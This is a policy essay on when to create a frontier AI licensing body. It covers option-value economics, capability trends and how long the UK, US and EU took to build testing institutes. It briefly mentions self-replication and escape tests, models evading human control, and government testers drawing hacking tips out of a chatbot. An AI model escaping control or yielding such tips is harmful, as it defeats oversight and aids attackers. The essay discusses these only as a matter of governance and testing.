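# Building frontier AI regulators in advance and the cost of approval regimes with little to decide

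## What is a frontier AI licence, and when would a licensing body be idle?

A frontier AI licence is a public authority's permission to train or release one of the most capable AI models of the day. Calls for such licences became prominent in the United States in 2023, and the debate since then has been as much about when to introduce licensing as whether to. Supporters of an early start want the licensing body in place before it is needed, because a competent regulator takes years to build, dangerous capabilities may arrive suddenly, and an existing body preserves the option to act. Critics reply that progress may slow, leaving the body with little to decide for years while its fees and delays keep newcomers out, established firms learn to influence it, and the public loses faith in it. AI is advancing fast at the moment, so that slowdown may never happen.

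### Knowing, inspecting, stopping

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. Under this relative definition, there are always frontier models, whether or not any are dangerous. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the white paper that brought the term into policy, uses it more narrowly for highly capable models that could severely threaten public safety, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. If all models were harmless, a licensing body would have none to license under the narrow definition, but it would still have some under the relative one.

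Governments can regulate such models in several ways. The lightest is registration, which requires a developer to tell an authority that it or its model exists, but not to get permission to continue. Reporting rules also require the developer to give the authority specified information, such as test results or incidents. Transparency rules require the developer to publish information, such as a safety framework explaining what dangers it tests for and how it will respond. California's SB 53 works largely this way. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, summarised it and other sets of rules for laboratory staff in January 2026.

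All of these give a government information. To check that the information is true, officials also need a power to inspect, which lets them order audits, visit sites or test the model directly. An approval regime, also called licensing, goes further and lets the government stop a project. The developer must get permission before training or releasing a model, and the authority can refuse or withdraw that permission.

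President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including their security measures and the results of their safety tests. Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in an article also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, doubted that the government could have done much to stop a company if the Commerce Department had learned from a report that it was about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. The president had emergency powers, the Federal Trade Commission could pursue unfair business practices, and the Energy Department had some authority over information about weapons of mass destruction, but Congress had designed none of these powers for that purpose. For the riskiest systems, they wanted the company to make a "safety case", an argument with evidence that the system poses no unacceptable risk,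 because the company knows far more about its model than the regulator does.

A licence can also apply at different points in a model's life. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, separates the computing hardware, the training and the release. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. A licence for release alone resembles drug approval, and it comes too late if a rival state steals the model during training. Anderljung and colleagues add that companies may use a model internally without ever releasing it. They point out that some fields already require permission at the development stage. In the United States, for example, the builder of an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate even to test it.

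### The proposals of 2023

The best-known call for licensing came at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, whose transcript is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a regulator that would license any work above a set level of capability and could revoke those licences. He also wanted independent audits and specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, asked for a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration gives drugs, followed by monitoring by an agency that could recall products. Christina Montgomery of IBM instead wanted rules for particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency, though she allowed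 that some tools might need a licence when Senator Lindsey Graham pressed her.

Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licensing scheme was for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work), not for what models could do at the time. He said that reaching it might take a long time. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked what the threshold for a licence should be, Altman said that an amount of computation would be easiest to write into law but that he would prefer a list of capabilities. His examples were a model that can manipulate people's beliefs and one that could help to create new biological agents.

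Anderljung and colleagues published their white paper two months later. Several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which is relevant to the question of industry influence. They named three building blocks: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting to keep regulators informed, and a way to make developers comply. Licensing was the strictest of the compliance options, and they reserved it for activities where the evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They also warned that premature rules might become fixed before anyone understood the technology, and suggested that governments start with safety standards, registration and reporting.

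Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley then included licensing in a bipartisan legislative framework. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of how approval regulation for AI might work, quotes the framework's terms. A developer would get a licence only if it maintained programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting, and the regulator could audit any company that applied.

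Altman's answer to Hirono and the white paper together imply that a licensing agency opened in 2023 would have had nothing dangerous enough to license. Both called for creating the agency before it had work to do, and the case for that depends on how soon there would be something to license.

### Slower pretraining is not a plateau

Developers make a large language model mostly by pretraining, which means running a neural network over a huge quantity of text and adjusting it until it predicts the next word well. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo 2025) describes the pattern, called scaling, that drove the field for several years. As developers add computing power and data, the prediction error falls along a curve smooth enough that they can roughly forecast the result of a training run before paying for it. Lower error has tended to go with more useful models, though it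 doesn't guarantee them.

But scaling gets expensive and the text runs short. Caputo cites an estimate that the world's stock of text is about 300 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Leading models used around 15 trillion, so developers could use about twenty times as much. The computation in a pretraining run is roughly proportional to the size of the model times the amount of text, so a developer who enlarged both twentyfold would need about 400 times the computation. Anderljung and Korinek cite a growth rate of 4.2 times a year in the computation used to train notable AI systems. At that rate the text would last about four years, or less if much of it is poor quality.

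Such limits put a ceiling on what pretraining alone can achieve, which Caputo calls the "pretraining frontier". A developer who reaches it can still improve a model in other ways, such as training it through trial and error on problems with checkable answers, or letting it work for longer on each question, as "reasoning" models do. A slowdown in pretraining is therefore not necessarily a plateau, which is a sustained period in which the capabilities of the best models rise little by any method. Only a plateau would leave a licensing body without new dangers to assess. If pretraining alone slowed, the body would have as much to do as before, and a rule based on training computation might direct it to the wrong models.

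### The wall of 2024 and 2025

Late in 2024 several news outlets reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were disappointed with their latest big pretraining runs. Some eminent researchers agreed that scaling had stalled and blamed a shortage of data, while others disagreed. In January 2025 Caputo took the reports seriously but did not conclude that regulation could wait. Reasoning models were still improving, so Caputo argued that governments should rely less on pretraining scale and more on transparency, monitoring of other inputs and regulators' own skill.

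GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, revived the idea that AI progress had hit a wall. By then there was a fairly good way to measure that progress. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks and tried AI models on the same tasks. They defined a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, reported that METR had scored GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes, against 1 hour 50 minutes for the previous best, xAI's Grok 4. That was an improvement, but it disappointed people who had expected a leap. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote on X that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong, because they had assumed that one model would race ahead, whereas the leading models were bunching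 together. On that view, there was no need to rush to create a licensing body.

The same data can also be read as evidence that progress had sped up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) had thought horizons of eight hours possible by August 2025, and he accepted that no very large jump had come. But he also calculated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. Progress was therefore perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, though it fell short of the boldest forecasts.

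The time horizon then began to double faster. METR (2026) revised its task set in January and estimated a doubling time of about 131 days for models since 2023. That month Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the best horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. Few tasks were long enough to test the model properly, so the plausible range was 5 to 66 hours, and she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

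METR's latest update, dated 20 November 2026, covers the abilities of public models that are relevant to AI research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that these abilities are improving quickly and that the gains are getting harder to measure. Cotra had the same difficulty in March.

The growth rate of the time horizon looks more reliable than its length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes the more serious objection that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. At a stricter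 standard of 80% success, Naam found that estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times longer than the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times longer than the one in Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolated, but it did grow, so even Naam's evidence indicates that progress on messy work is continuing at a slower pace.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also provides evidence from inside a laboratory, based on unusually deep access to the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR saw no strong diminishing returns. Anthropic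 redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

No plateau exists today.

### When a licensing body would have little to decide

Progress could still slow later, because data, chips, electricity and money are finite and the alternatives to pretraining may have limits of their own. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025, but an agency that Congress creates by law normally stays until Congress abolishes it, even if AI progress slows. Anderljung and Korinek anticipated a possible slowdown, writing that if the pace of AI development slowed, policy could become more reactive and respond after more harms had appeared.

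An idle regime is an approval regime that keeps its staff, rules and fees while few or no models pose the danger it was built for. A plateau in AI capabilities would leave the regulator idle if it came below the level at which a model can do catastrophic harm. At a higher plateau, the regulator may have more work each year as other developers catch up with models that are already dangerous. Anderljung and Korinek note that a similarly capable open-source model appeared only about two years after OpenAI released GPT-3.

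A regulator can also have many applications to process but little to decide. Developers catch up to models below the danger level too, so if the licensing rules still covered those models, the regulator could process a growing number of applications without ever having reason to refuse one.

The critics' scenario therefore requires a long plateau that begins while models are still safe enough to go without a licence. Altman and the white paper both said in 2023 that models were at that stage. A plateau that began now would start at the capabilities of late 2026, so anyone who expects an idle regulator has to argue that models with those capabilities also need no licence.

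## Why build a licensing body before it is needed?

The main argument for building an AI regulator early is that a government that waits until it needs one will go without while it is being built. The fullest recent version of this argument is in *Radical Optionality* (2026), by the legal scholars Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock. Winter directs the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, and Bullock is a senior research fellow there. They want governments to spend heavily on the ability to regulate frontier AI while putting off most of the regulation. Much of their reasoning would also support a licensing body with nothing to license, so it is important to understand why they do not want licensing yet.

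### Four assumptions

Winter and Bullock start from these premises:

1. Transformative AI has a real chance of arriving within ten years. They mean AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what risks and benefits it will bring, or how best to handle them.
3. A technology that powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
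4. The institutions for that oversight take years to build, so society can't wait until the technology exists.

They leave others to defend the ten-year chance. In a shorter restatement in July, Bullock (2026) asks readers to accept only some possibility within about 15 years. They argue by analogy that oversight is needed. Someone can believe that governments overregulated nuclear power stations and still not want private citizens to buy nuclear weapons, and a transformative AI might be as important militarily as nuclear fission was.

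If some oversight is coming anyway, the question is whether it will be competent. That requires scarce experts, secure ways to test models and share the results, and carefully designed legal powers, so the work has to begin before anyone knows whether it will be wanted. But if nobody yet knows what the rules should contain, it's too early to write most of them. Winter and Bullock therefore separate the decision to build the capacity to regulate from the decision to use it, which people often treat as one. They would build the capacity now, mainly by hiring technical staff, testing models, collecting information from companies, protecting whistleblowers and helping laboratories guard their models against theft.

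The argument depends mostly on how long it takes to build a regulator. If a government could assemble a good one in a month, uncertainty about AI would be a reason to wait. But if it needs three years and has only six months' warning of a dangerous capability, it will be exposed to that danger for two and a half years. Winter and Bullock say only that the lead time is "years".

They also argue that people who dislike regulation have reason to want a prepared government. An unprepared government that suddenly realises society is about to change may regulate more harshly than it needs to or, worse, regulate incompetently and hurt companies without protecting anyone. They cite former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction that the US government would take over the development of advanced AI in about 2027 or 2028, and they compare such a project to a student staying up all night before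 an exam. Bullock adds that if the public suddenly demands regulation, companies may prefer a government that can regulate competently and narrowly.

It is plausible that unprepared governments would regulate more harshly, since officials who can't tell a dangerous model from a safe one may have to restrict both. But Winter and Bullock don't compare prepared and unprepared governments, and an agency with powers may look for reasons to use them, as they partly concede. Their main argument doesn't depend on the claim about harshness, because even if the late rules were perfect, the public would have been unprotected while the government wrote them.

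Winter and Bullock accept that their policies "would mostly be redundant" if AI progress reaches a plateau and it becomes clear that transformative systems are not on the horizon. Their argument therefore does not support keeping a regulator forever. But the second condition may take a long time to meet. Many people thought they saw a plateau in 2024 and 2025, and they were wrong. A government that dismissed its experts after one flat year would face the full lead time again if progress resumed.

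### Licensing later or at once

Winter and Bullock reject an "FDA-style" licensing regime, under which a company could develop only systems already proven safe. They think governments have been terrible at predicting technology. In 1992 Congress passed a law about home audio taping, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost immediately. The government's hands-off treatment of the early internet looks better in hindsight. Winter and Bullock also think regulatory regimes are hard to change once they exist, and they doubt that restricting AI in democracies would make a catastrophe less likely overall, because authoritarian states would keep developing it and powerful AI might itself prevent a war or a pandemic.

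Some safety advocates want a licensing authority immediately. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from the advocacy group ControlAI, proposes an independent US agency that would issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need one to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's reporting order. A data centre would need one if it could perform more than 10^17 operations a second. A data centre running at exactly that speed would take just over three years to train a model of 10^25 operations, so the rule would cover data centres much smaller than frontier training requires. A company would need the third kind of licence to build an application on a licensed model, though approval would be automatic if the application closely resembled an existing one. The agency could also order a dangerous model to be shut down.

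Under this plan, a developer would need permission if it used enough computation, whether or not anyone had evidence that its model was dangerous. The government would start using its regulatory capacity while still building it, and Winter and Bullock want to delay that use.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone further. Their bill, described in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability. It would also pause work on the most advanced permitted systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and then require federal approval before deployment. The pause addresses the lead-time problem differently, by making the industry wait until the regulator is ready, so companies and their customers bear the consequences of government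 delay. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, and many allied organisations took a position between these. In September they sent the Senate a letter asking for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits, but not for licences.

Winter and Bullock's last argument for their plan was that it could pass, while much more sweeping policies, such as a treaty against frontier AI development, had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. That argument has weakened since they made it in April. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators in September wanted the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, whose earlier bill on evaluating AI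 had been treated as a gesture, were pressing for a vote on AI legislation. Then the Democrats won Congress in November. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, found that the Sanders bill was gaining support, though it was unclear whether moderate Democrats would back it. President Trump, who had resisted calls for more oversight, can veto a bill. Licensing may well fail again, but capacity-building is no longer the only option for its supporters.

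### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Two papers from 1974 worked out the version that matters here. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered wild land that could not be restored once developed. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. The usual method was to replace each uncertain value with its average and choose the option worth more. Henry proved that this leads to too many irreversible decisions, even if the person deciding doesn't mind risk.

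A small invented example shows why. Suppose a forest is worth $60m if developed. If preserved, it will turn out to be worth either $100m or nothing, with equal probability, and scientists will soon know which. On average preservation is worth $50m, so the usual method recommends development. But an owner who waits can preserve the forest if it turns out to be valuable and develop it if not, which is worth $80m on average (half of $100m plus half of $60m). Waiting therefore beats the best immediate decision by $20m. If P is the value of preservation and D the value of development, the gain is

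E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D]),

where E means the average over what might happen. It is never negative, because choosing after learning the facts can't be worse on average than choosing before. Economists call it quasi-option value, to distinguish it from an older idea that depended on people's dislike of risk.

The same reasoning applies to businesses. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) pointed out that most investments are hard to reverse but can be delayed. A firm that could build a factory holds something like a call option, a right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Building now uses up the option, and the firm should count that loss as part of the cost. In the 1990s, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed this idea into a general theory of investment, usually called real options. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in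 Environmental Economics*, showed that their formula is equivalent to the one for the forest.

Fisher also stated the condition on which both depend: postponing a decision has value only if the decision-maker learns something by waiting. For AI, this is a reason for a government to hire testers and collect information even while it holds off on licensing. A government that does neither gains little from another year of delay, except perhaps what it learns from news of an accident.

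The forest example also leaves out lead time. The owner can start clearing the day after the scientists report, but a government without a regulator can't start licensing the day after a dangerous capability appears. Doing nothing therefore doesn't really keep the option of licensing open, because the government must first pay for staff. Winter and Bullock want governments to fund the staff now but not start licensing yet.

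The theory doesn't establish how large the value is. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, finds few estimates. One study of forests in Costa Rica found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that ordinary questions about what the forest was worth mattered considerably more. A survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa put the value of another year's learning at over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. These results differ too much for anyone to apply a figure from forests or lakes to AI.

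### Harm that lasts and rules that last

Option value is often used to argue for caution about technology, but it can equally support caution about regulation. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) compares the two arguments. A pollution rule makes firms spend money they can't recover, which is a reason to wait for better information, but the damage from pollution may be permanent, which is a reason to act early. An ordinary comparison of average costs and benefits accounts for neither reason.

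Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple example of a policy that costs $2bn and ends emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of harm a year for the first ten years, then either $10 or $30 a year, with equal probability. The government can adopt the policy now, or wait ten years and adopt it only if the harm turns out to be high. By an ordinary cost-benefit calculation, adopting it now is worthwhile because the benefits exceed the costs by $0.5bn, but waiting is worth $0.087bn more.

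That margin is small, and either of two changes reverses it. In the original case, 2% of the pollution disappears each year. If only 1% does, the damage lasts longer and acting now is better by $0.162bn. If the pollution disappears at the original rate but the government can recover 90% of the policy's cost by cancelling it after ten years, acting now is better by $0.098bn. In this example, the government would cancel the policy only if it could recover at least 62.5% of the cost, so a lower recovery rate would not help.

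For AI, the equivalent of lasting pollution would be a catastrophe, or perhaps a stolen model that nobody can retrieve. The equivalent of the unrecoverable cost would be a licensing regime that outlives its purpose, along with the companies that never started because of it. Winter and Bullock's belief that regulation is hard to undo therefore supports their preference for waiting. The case for starting early would be stronger if Congress could easily abolish a licensing agency or if the law had an expiry date, so supporters of licensing have a good reason to make their regime easy to end.

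Greater uncertainty can strengthen the case for waiting. When Pindyck widened the possible harm per ton from $10 or $30 to $0 or $40, keeping the average the same, the advantage of waiting rose from $0.087bn to $0.506bn. Waiting became more valuable because the government could avoid paying for a policy that turned out to be useless. This weakens the argument that uncertainty about AI is sufficient reason to license it now.

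Pollution accumulates slowly, and Pindyck notes that a short delay in regulating it adds only the emissions from that period. An AI catastrophe, however, could happen all at once during the delay. The case for building a regulator early therefore depends on how likely such a catastrophe is in a given year, how bad it would be, and how quickly the government could respond.

### An invented example

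The numbers here are invented to show how those quantities interact. Suppose a dangerous AI capability has a 5% chance each year of appearing by surprise, and society then loses $20bn a year until the government can regulate it competently. The government needs three years to do so if it starts with nothing, half a year if it has trained staff, and no time if it already runs an approval regime. The staff cost $0.2bn a year. Running the approval regime costs a further $1bn a year, including both public spending and the burden on companies.

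The average loss per year is the chance of a surprise times the yearly cost of being unprepared times the lead time. With nothing in place, that is 0.05 × $20bn × 3, or $3bn.

| Arrangement | Lead time | Expected loss per year | Running cost per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 years | $3.0bn | $0 | $3.0bn |
| Trained staff | 0.5 years | $0.5bn | $0.2bn | $0.7bn |
| Staff and live approval | 0 years | $0 | $1.2bn | $1.2bn |

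Hiring the staff saves an expected $2.5bn a year and costs $0.2bn, so it is clearly worthwhile. Adding live approval is not, because it saves only another $0.5bn and costs $1bn. The staff would break even if the yearly chance of a surprise were 0.4%, since 0.004 × $20bn × 2.5 years is $0.2bn, while live approval would need a chance of at least 10%. Between those two figures, the best policy is roughly what Winter and Bullock recommend, so someone who puts the chance at 3% can agree on it with someone who puts it at 8%.

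The result depends heavily on whether the staff stay ready. Suppose that after years without a dangerous model to examine, the best people leave and the rest lose touch, and the government would need two years to respond to a surprise. The staff would then save $1bn a year, still more than the $0.2bn they cost, and their break-even chance would rise to 1%. If officials running live approval stayed sharp by handling applications, that arrangement would save two years of exposure, worth $2bn a year, for $1bn. Its break-even chance would fall to 2.5%, and it would become the cheapest of the three arrangements.

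An approval regime with little to decide might lose just as much expertise, however. Its officials would process applications for harmless models, which may be poor practice for judging a dangerous one. If they also needed two years, the total would be $3.2bn a year, more than the $3bn for having nothing at all. So the loss of expertise through idleness can be an argument for or against live approval, depending on whether routine work keeps officials ready.

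A plateau in AI progress would lower the chance of a surprise. If that chance were 1% a year, staff who could respond in six months would save $0.5bn and still be worth their cost, while staff who needed two years would only just break even. A live approval regime would not be worth its cost even if it worked instantly.

The example understates the benefit of licensing because it spreads the harm evenly over time. Some of the harm might come on the day of release, and only a regulator with the power to refuse permission could prevent that. Suppose the surprise did an extra $10bn of damage at once. With staff who needed half a year, live approval would then break even at a 5% chance of a surprise, since it would prevent $20bn of harm each time. That assumes the regulator always spots the danger. If it did so only half the time, the immediate damage would have to be $30bn for live approval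 to break even. This is the best argument for ControlAI's position over Winter and Bullock's, but it depends on the regulator recognising a danger that surprised everyone else.

### Should the spending be almost unlimited?

Winter and Bullock say that the money, effort and political capital a government puts into keeping its options open can be "almost unlimited". They argue that even if a measure had a 95% chance of being wasted, a 5% chance of "some positive impact" on the most important invention in history would justify the investment a thousand times over. The only drawback they take seriously is harm to innovation.

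Part of this does follow from their premises. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a good outcome is worth $100 trillion more than a bad one. Then a $1bn programme pays for itself if it raises the chance of the good outcome by one in 100,000. With stakes that high, it would be silly to understaff a testing institute to save a few hundred million dollars. Winter and Bullock note that Britain funds its AI Security Institute about ten times as generously as the United States funds its counterpart, and they think even Britain spends far too little.

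But "some positive impact" could be any size, so however large the stakes are, a particular measure still needs an estimate of how much it would help. At the same stakes, a 5% chance of improving the odds by one in a billion is worth $5,000. For a $1bn programme with a 5% chance of success to be worth a thousand times its cost, success would have to improve the odds by 20 percentage points, which few government programmes could promise.

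More money also helps only up to a point, because only so many people can evaluate a frontier model well. Winter and Bullock blame recruitment problems on slow hiring procedures as well as low pay. Once a government has recruited the good candidates, the next billion buys much less than the first. Political capital is even scarcer. Winter and Bullock recommend their plan partly because it is politically realistic, which would hardly matter if governments had almost unlimited political capital.

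The argument would also justify the licensing that Winter and Bullock reject. If licensing lowered the chance of a $100 trillion loss by one in 1,000, it would be worth $100bn, far more than the $1bn a year in the example. They can answer that delaying transformative AI would cost even more, since its benefits may be as vast as its risks. That's a fair reply, but it depends on how much delay licensing would cause and how much risk it would remove. ControlAI could accept the theory of option value and disagree only about those two quantities.

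The value of trained staff is also not "almost unlimited" if AI progress plateaus. At a 5% yearly chance of surprise, the staff in the example are worth at most $2.5bn a year. At 1% they are worth $0.5bn, or $0.2bn if their skills have also declined.

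## How long does it take to build a competent AI regulator?

Winter and Bullock say that the institutions to oversee AI take years to build, but not how many. Britain, the United States and the European Union have been building theirs since 2023 or early 2024, which provides some evidence. Britain published its first tests of AI models six months after founding its institute. The EU took two and a half years to go from setting up an office to having enforcement powers, and neither Britain nor the United States has yet given its testers power over developers. So a regulator does take years to build, but a team that can test models takes much less time.

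### Britain: good testers without powers

Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), they told Sunak that the pace of development surprised even them. Sunak announced the institute that November, and it began evaluating models the same month, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. On 20 May 2024 it published its first technical results in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024), which covered hacking, chemistry, biology, models' ability to act autonomously and the strength of their safeguards.

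The UK AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). By May 2026 it had about 100 staff and £360m of government backing. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public because of its hacking ability, and the institute released its findings six days later. Its testers also got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

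Hiring was difficult but possible. The New York Times reports that pay below the senior leadership is at most £145,000 a year and that many of the staff gave up packages worth millions at AI companies. Some came from the intelligence agencies, which probably helped because new recruits to secret work usually wait months for security clearance.

But after three years, the institute still sees only what companies choose to show it. It has no regulatory power, and developers don't tell it how they train their models. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. According to the Financial Times, as cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first major model a company had withheld from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations did get access, and Anthropic gave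 no public explanation.

The government has responded mainly with more money. In October the Treasury announced another £120m for the institute (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, HM Treasury, 2026). That may pay for better tests, but it won't get the institute access to a model that the developer refuses to hand over. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked companies to be transparent and to work with the institute on new standards. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) mentions no duty on them to do so.

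### The United States: quick work, then upheaval

President Biden's administration also announced its institute in November 2023, in the Commerce Department. Nine months later the institute signed its first agreements for access to unreleased models, with OpenAI and Anthropic. It published its first evaluation under them three months after that, jointly with the British institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, but the technical work continued. That October, OpenAI and Anthropic described voluntary work with CAISI and the British institute to strengthen their safeguards, as Whittaker recounts in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. By May 2026 CAISI had completed at least 40 evaluations of models before their release.

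The US center carried out its forty evaluations on $10m a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. That is a lot of evaluations for the money, though the count doesn't show how thorough each one was.

CAISI then lost two directors within a few months. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In June the administration restricted the center's work and what it could publish, and by August members of Congress were asking why its reports had stopped.

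In the autumn the center got a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan to have three of its senior officials report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked center staff to report to it informally. The center still had no permanent director, and the head of its parent institute was filling in.

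Some people think the move could bring CAISI more influence and money, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to suit the industry. Both could happen. But the turmoil came while AI was progressing very fast, when the government had most reason to want a stable testing team.

### The European Union: the power to compel

The European Commission set up its AI Office in January 2024. It planned for about 140 staff and had more than 125 by the following year. But many of them promote AI or work on other parts of the EU's AI Act, so the group that deals with dangerous models is much smaller.

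The Office's first big product was the Code of Practice, which explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the Act. Independent experts began drafting it in autumn 2024, missed the May 2025 deadline, and finished in July, three weeks before the duties took effect. Signing is voluntary, but the duties bind developers whether or not they sign. Most of the leading American developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

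For the first year the Commission could not enforce those duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. This is not an approval regime, because developers can still release a model without permission, but the Commission can have a model withdrawn after release, which neither CAISSI nor the British institute can do.

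Four months is too short to judge how well the Office uses these powers, but EU bodies have tended to get new models late. The British institute tested Mythos in April. By mid-June the Commission had only "recently" gained access to Anthropic's latest models, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). In September Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency Mythos 5 when Mythos 5.1 was already out. That agency is separate from the AI Office, so this was not a test of the new powers. Still, a government that examines the previous model may miss what is new in the current one.

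### What was slow

| Step | Time from the founding of the body |
|---|---|
| First published model tests | 6 months in Britain, 12 in the United States |
| First agreements for access to unreleased models | 9 months in the United States |
| Detailed guidance for developers | 18 months in the EU |
| Power to compel developers | 30 months in the EU; none yet in Britain or the United States |

The technical work was fairly quick, even with government pay and hiring. Access to models took longer because it had to be negotiated, and companies could still withhold a model years later. Legal authority took by far the longest. The EU's figure of 30 months understates the time needed, because the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than five years before it could enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Part of that time was deliberate, to let companies and officials prepare. Legislators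 also added most of the rules for these models only after the original proposal.

Governments can move faster in an emergency. In June 2026 the US government used export controls against Anthropic's newest models within days of a launch. But lead time means the time needed to regulate competently, and an official who uses whatever power is available may stop a model without being able to say what would make it safe to release.

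In the invented example, a trained staff takes half a year to respond to a surprise, which is plausible if the necessary law already exists. If Congress still has to pass one, the example's slower case of two years looks more realistic, so hiring the staff is only part of the preparation.

### How courts could delay an American licence

A US licensing agency would have to get through several legal stages that a voluntary testing programme avoids. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) cautiously conclude that a rule requiring approval for AI models would survive these stages, but they worry about the time it would take.

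The first stage is getting authority from Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency to decide matters of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that licensing would need a new statute, so a president couldn't turn CAISSI into a licensing body without Congress.

Next the agency has to write detailed rules. Normally it must publish a draft, invite comments and answer the important ones before issuing the final version. Mark and Scher consider this the largest obstacle to approval regulation, because models may change considerably while officials are answering comments on the old ones. Congress could reduce the problem by putting the main duties in the statute and letting the agency issue temporary rules immediately.

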